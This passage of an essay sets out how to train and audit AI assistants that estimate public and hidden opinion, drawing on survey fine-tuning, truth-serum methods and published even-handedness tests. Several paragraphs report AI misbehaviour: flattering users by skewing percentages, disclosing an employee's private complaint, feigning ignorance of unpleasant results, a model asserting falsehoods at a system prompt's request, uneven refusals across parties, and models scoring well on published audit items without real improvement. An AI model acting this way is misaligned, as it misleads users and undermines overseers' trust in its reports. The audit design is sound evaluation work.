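Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models directly on what groups of people told pollsters. They compiled a dataset called SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairings of an American group with its answers to a question. The model reads a question and a description of a group, such as people who live in the South, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training moves these probabilities towards the shares of the group that chose each answer, by reducing the sum

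D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where *p* is the share of people who chose an answer and *q* is the model's probability for it. If 60% of a group dislikes attendance rules and the model puts the figure at 30%, D is 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.7) = 0.19. At 55% it falls to 0.005, and at 60% it is zero. Reducing D amounts to using another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

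Suh and colleagues trained models on questions from Pew Research Center, then tested them on other Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.10 means the model was off by 10 percentage points. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

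| Prediction | Distance on other Pew questions | Distance on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Model with its best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across the four models tested, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. The improvement carried over to groups that weren't in the training data. Putting survey results in the prompt didn't work nearly as well. When the prompt for Llama 3 70B included five similar questions with their real results, the model's distance on the Pew questions was 0.166, which was worse than without them. Even after fine-tuning, its distance was about three times what sampling the respondents again would produce.

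Other researchers have fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey to match the answers of whole countries. Suh and colleagues see their method as a tool for planning surveys, not a replacement for respondents. The method would help an assistant that has found no relevant poll, as long as the assistant labels the result as an estimate. But the training data contain what people told pollsters about themselves, not their guesses about each other, so this training doesn't teach a model to find perception gaps. A developer could add surveys that cover both, such as the 125-country climate survey.

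More accurate estimates for narrow groups would also make guesses about a small team more revealing. This is a reason to keep the candidate rule's ban on such guesses even if models get much better at making them.

### Paying people to be honest

Better training data would require people to answer surveys honestly even when nobody can check their answers. In 2004 the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward this, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. If a share *x* of people give an answer and the average prediction for it is *y* (a geometric mean), everyone who gave it earns

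ln(x / y)

The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone on the employee's team predicts that 20% will say they dislike the office rule, but 60% do. Those who say they dislike it earn ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10 points, while those who say they like it earn ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, under a proper scoring rule.

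This can reward honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who dislikes the rule therefore expects "dislike" to be more common than her colleagues predict on average, so that answer gives her the best expected score.

The argument assumes that everybody else is answering honestly. If the other eleven critics on the team all plan to praise the rule, only 5% of answers will be "dislike", and the one honest critic will score ln(0.05 / 0.2) = −1.39. She would have scored higher by joining in the praise. Prelec showed that universal honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the first to lie, but this doesn't help a group that is already lying. Also, if she thinks her manager might see the answers, a reward of a few dollars won't make up for the risk to her job.

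In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a related method for questions with a factual answer. It picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than was predicted. Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes. Suppose 60% do, but people predict on average that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% against a predicted 25%, so the method chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. It works because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't.

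The method would pick "dislike" for the office rule in the team where 60% dislike it and the average guess is 20%. It would also pick "dislike" in the team where 40% dislike it and the average guess is 5%, although most of that team likes the rule. The method finds views that are more common than people think, and such a view may be neither correct nor held by a majority. The critics are reporting their own opinion of the rule, not a fact about it that everyone else has missed.

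Synthetic respondents wouldn't help, because the same model would supply both the answers and the predictions. But Prelec's methods collect both from real people, and these are the two figures an assistant needs to identify a hidden majority.

### Designing an audit

An audit tests the finished assistant, however its developer trained it. A useful one would need several kinds of questions.

| Test question | What a good answer does |
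|---|---|
| A survey found a hidden majority | Gives both figures and explains that the view is more common than people think |
| A survey found a gap but no hidden majority | Reports the gap without calling the majority hidden |
| A survey found that people guess about right | Doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding anything |
| Nobody has surveyed the subject | Admits this, or gives a rough estimate and labels it |
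| Two surveys are identical except that the politics are reversed | Treats them alike |
| The same question concerns one person, a team of eight, a firm of 120 or a country | Estimates opinion only for the firm and the country |

If the surveys are old, the auditor can't tell whether a model remembers the results or can work them out. The auditor should therefore use some results published after the model's training data ends. For the politically reversed pairs, the auditor should supply invented results, so that the evidence on both sides is the same.

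Developers already use unanswerable questions to test for prejudice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a standard test with questions such as which of two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown", and the model got all such questions right. When the missing fact was added, the model answered 89.9% of the questions correctly. It was slightly more likely to claim that it couldn't tell if the true answer fitted a stereotype. An auditor should look for the same habit with hidden opinions, since an assistant might claim not to know a survey result because it is unpleasant.

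An audit should first measure the average distance between the assistant's figures and the survey's, separately for what people think and for what they guess others think. The direction of the errors also matters. Chapala and colleagues counted a prompt change as reducing social desirability bias only if the model's answers moved closer to people's overall and also leaned less towards the approved option. A model's answers can move closer overall without leaning less towards the approved option, for example if the model gets the balance between the two less approved options right.

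An auditor can measure flattery by asking each question twice, once as a user who supports a policy and once as a user who opposes it. If the assistant's percentages consistently shift towards the user's side, it is flattering its users, even if its answers are right on average.

To test whether an assistant discloses private opinions, an auditor could put invented messages from eight employees into a company's search system, including one in which Tom privately complains about the office rule. The auditor would then ask the assistant what Tom thinks, both directly and indirectly, for instance by asking it to rank the team by enthusiasm. The auditor should repeat the test without the complaint. If the assistant's refusals differ consistently between the two versions, they reveal whether Tom complained.

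For sourcing, he would check whether each cited survey exists, supports the figure and covers the right population, and whether the assistant labelled its own estimates. Anthropic has tested one step of this, whether models search the web. On more than 600 questions about the US midterms, including some about polling, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The test did not measure how well the models used the results, and in Powdthavee and Geiger's study real opinion data made two models' predictions worse.

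### Why most alarms could be false

A model can do well on most of these questions and still be wrong most of the time when it announces a hidden majority. Suppose 10 of 100 questions involve a hidden majority. The model flags 80% of these, which is 8, and wrongly flags 15% of the other 90, which is 13.5. The share of its flags that are right is

8 / (8 + 13.5) = 0.37

so about 63% of the hidden majorities it reports don't exist.

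Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the model caught all ten, 43% of its flags would be right. If it caught only eight but cut its false alarm rate from 15% to 5%, 64% would be right. Developers should therefore put more effort into getting the model to recognise ordinary agreement.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions in an audit involved hidden majorities, 84% of the same model's flags would be right. An auditor who tests the model on famous cases of pluralistic ignorance would make it look far more reliable than it is. Nobody knows what share of users' real questions involve a hidden majority, so an audit should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately and show what they imply for several possible shares.

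The audit also needs plenty of controls. With only 90 controls, a measured false-alarm rate of 15% is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 24%. Even if the 80% detection rate were exact, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 27% to 50%.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI already run large tests that cover part of this audit. Anthropic's uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, and each pair presents opposing political perspectives on the same topic. According to Anthropic, a Claude model grades whether the answers to both prompts have comparable depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score badly.

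In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. It also refused 2.1% of the prompts, while Mythos 5 refused 5.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests to write humorous political stories or to persuade the user of a position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

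The latest even-handedness score is 99%, for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It comes second-hand from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article by a largely automated news site. The site did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for this result on the Anthropic pages it checked. Anthropic occasionally updates its test, so the rise from 95% to 99% may partly reflect changes in the test.

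OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A grader model scores each answer from 0 to 1, where a lower score means less bias. The signs of bias are dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side selectively and refusing without good reason.

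GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The models were close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on angry ones, and angry liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so the scores are weak evidence about ChatGPT today, though the method is still useful.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often political responses are biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses did, up to 0.17% of the political ones could be biased. That is still low, but the estimate depends on the same kind of grader.

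Neither test can show whether claims about hidden opinion are true. An assistant that falsely told both left-wing and right-wing users that most people secretly agreed with them would be even-handed. OpenAI's grader might flag the answers for inflaming users' views, but it couldn't detect that the percentages were wrong without the survey data. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so the test doesn't cover how an assistant chooses which polls to cite.

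Even-handedness and honesty can also change in opposite directions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which was more even-handed than Mythos 5, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something false, when it judged the claim to be fairly harmless. An employer's instruction to tell staff that everyone enjoys the office might well look harmless to a model. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 admitted ignorance less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

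### What outsiders can check

A Claude model grades Claude's answers and may share its blind spots, but Anthropic has published its questions and method, so anyone can repeat the test with a different grader. The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 mirrored pairs of its own and used graders from other companies. The graders judged Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates could be anywhere from 82% to 100%, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the 99%.

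The site learned more by repeating single questions. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ten times for an email connected with a Republican neighbour and ten times for a Democratic version. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, but one pair of questions can't show a general bias. An auditor who asked each question only once could easily have missed the difference.

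Independent testers can also reach much harsher conclusions when they apply more criteria. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Their combined answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's scores, because an answer that treated both sides alike could still fail this test by relying on a poor source. Checking the choice of sources is a large part of auditing answers about hidden opinion.

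Outsiders could run most of the audit above through an ordinary account. To test what an employer could make the assistant do, they could pay for access to the model, write a system prompt telling it to cite only surveys in which staff say they enjoy the office, and see whether it complies. They can't see a real employer's prompt, but that employer's staff could ask the audit's questions and compare the answers with those from the public version.

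Only the developer can count how often its assistant tells real users about hidden majorities, and on which subjects. The developer could publish these totals, or let outside researchers compile them through a system such as Anthropic Insights. The totals would show whether the assistant mentions mostly left-wing or right-wing majorities.

A model trained on published audit questions will score well on them without necessarily improving at anything else. Auditors should therefore keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI has released a broader test, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of examples to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. This is a sensible way to find rules that a model ignores, but it provides far too few examples per rule to measure a false-alarm rate.

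### Testing the effect on users

An assistant could pass the whole audit and still mislead people, because the audit covers its answers but not what users do with them. A user might read that 60% of office workers dislike attendance rules, overlook the warning about her own team, and expect support she doesn't have. A randomised trial could measure how often this happens.

Researchers could recruit teams of about 20 people from many firms and randomly give each team one of two versions of an assistant. One version would follow the candidate rule, and the other would decline all questions about hidden opinion. Randomising whole teams is better than randomising individuals, because one person who speaks up at a meeting affects everybody there.

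Before the trial, an outside survey company would privately ask everyone what they think of several workplace rules. It would also ask them to estimate what share of their team, and of the country's office workers, agrees. Participants would then use the assistant to prepare for a real meeting about the rules, and answer the same questions afterwards and again two months later. The researchers would keep each team's results from its managers. They would also record who raised objections at the meeting, who got support, and whether anyone later regretted speaking.

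Guesses about both the country and the team matter because the assistant would give figures only for the country. If the assistant works well, guesses about the country should become more accurate, and guesses about the team should move only as far as the national figure justifies. If people use the national figure as their guess about the team, the assistant will help teams that resemble the country and mislead the rest.

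The trial should include rules that most of a team likes as well as rules that most of a team secretly dislikes. More objections alone wouldn't show that the assistant had succeeded, because an assistant that invented hidden majorities would produce them too. When most of a team likes a rule, a good assistant shouldn't lead people to think the team opposes it.

Suppose 10% of people would raise an objection without the information, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. If people acted independently, the researchers would need about 680 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. But teammates influence each other. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same team, the required number would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, or about 1,330 people (67 teams) in each group. A trial of this size would be large for a university but small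 for a company whose assistant talks with millions of people.
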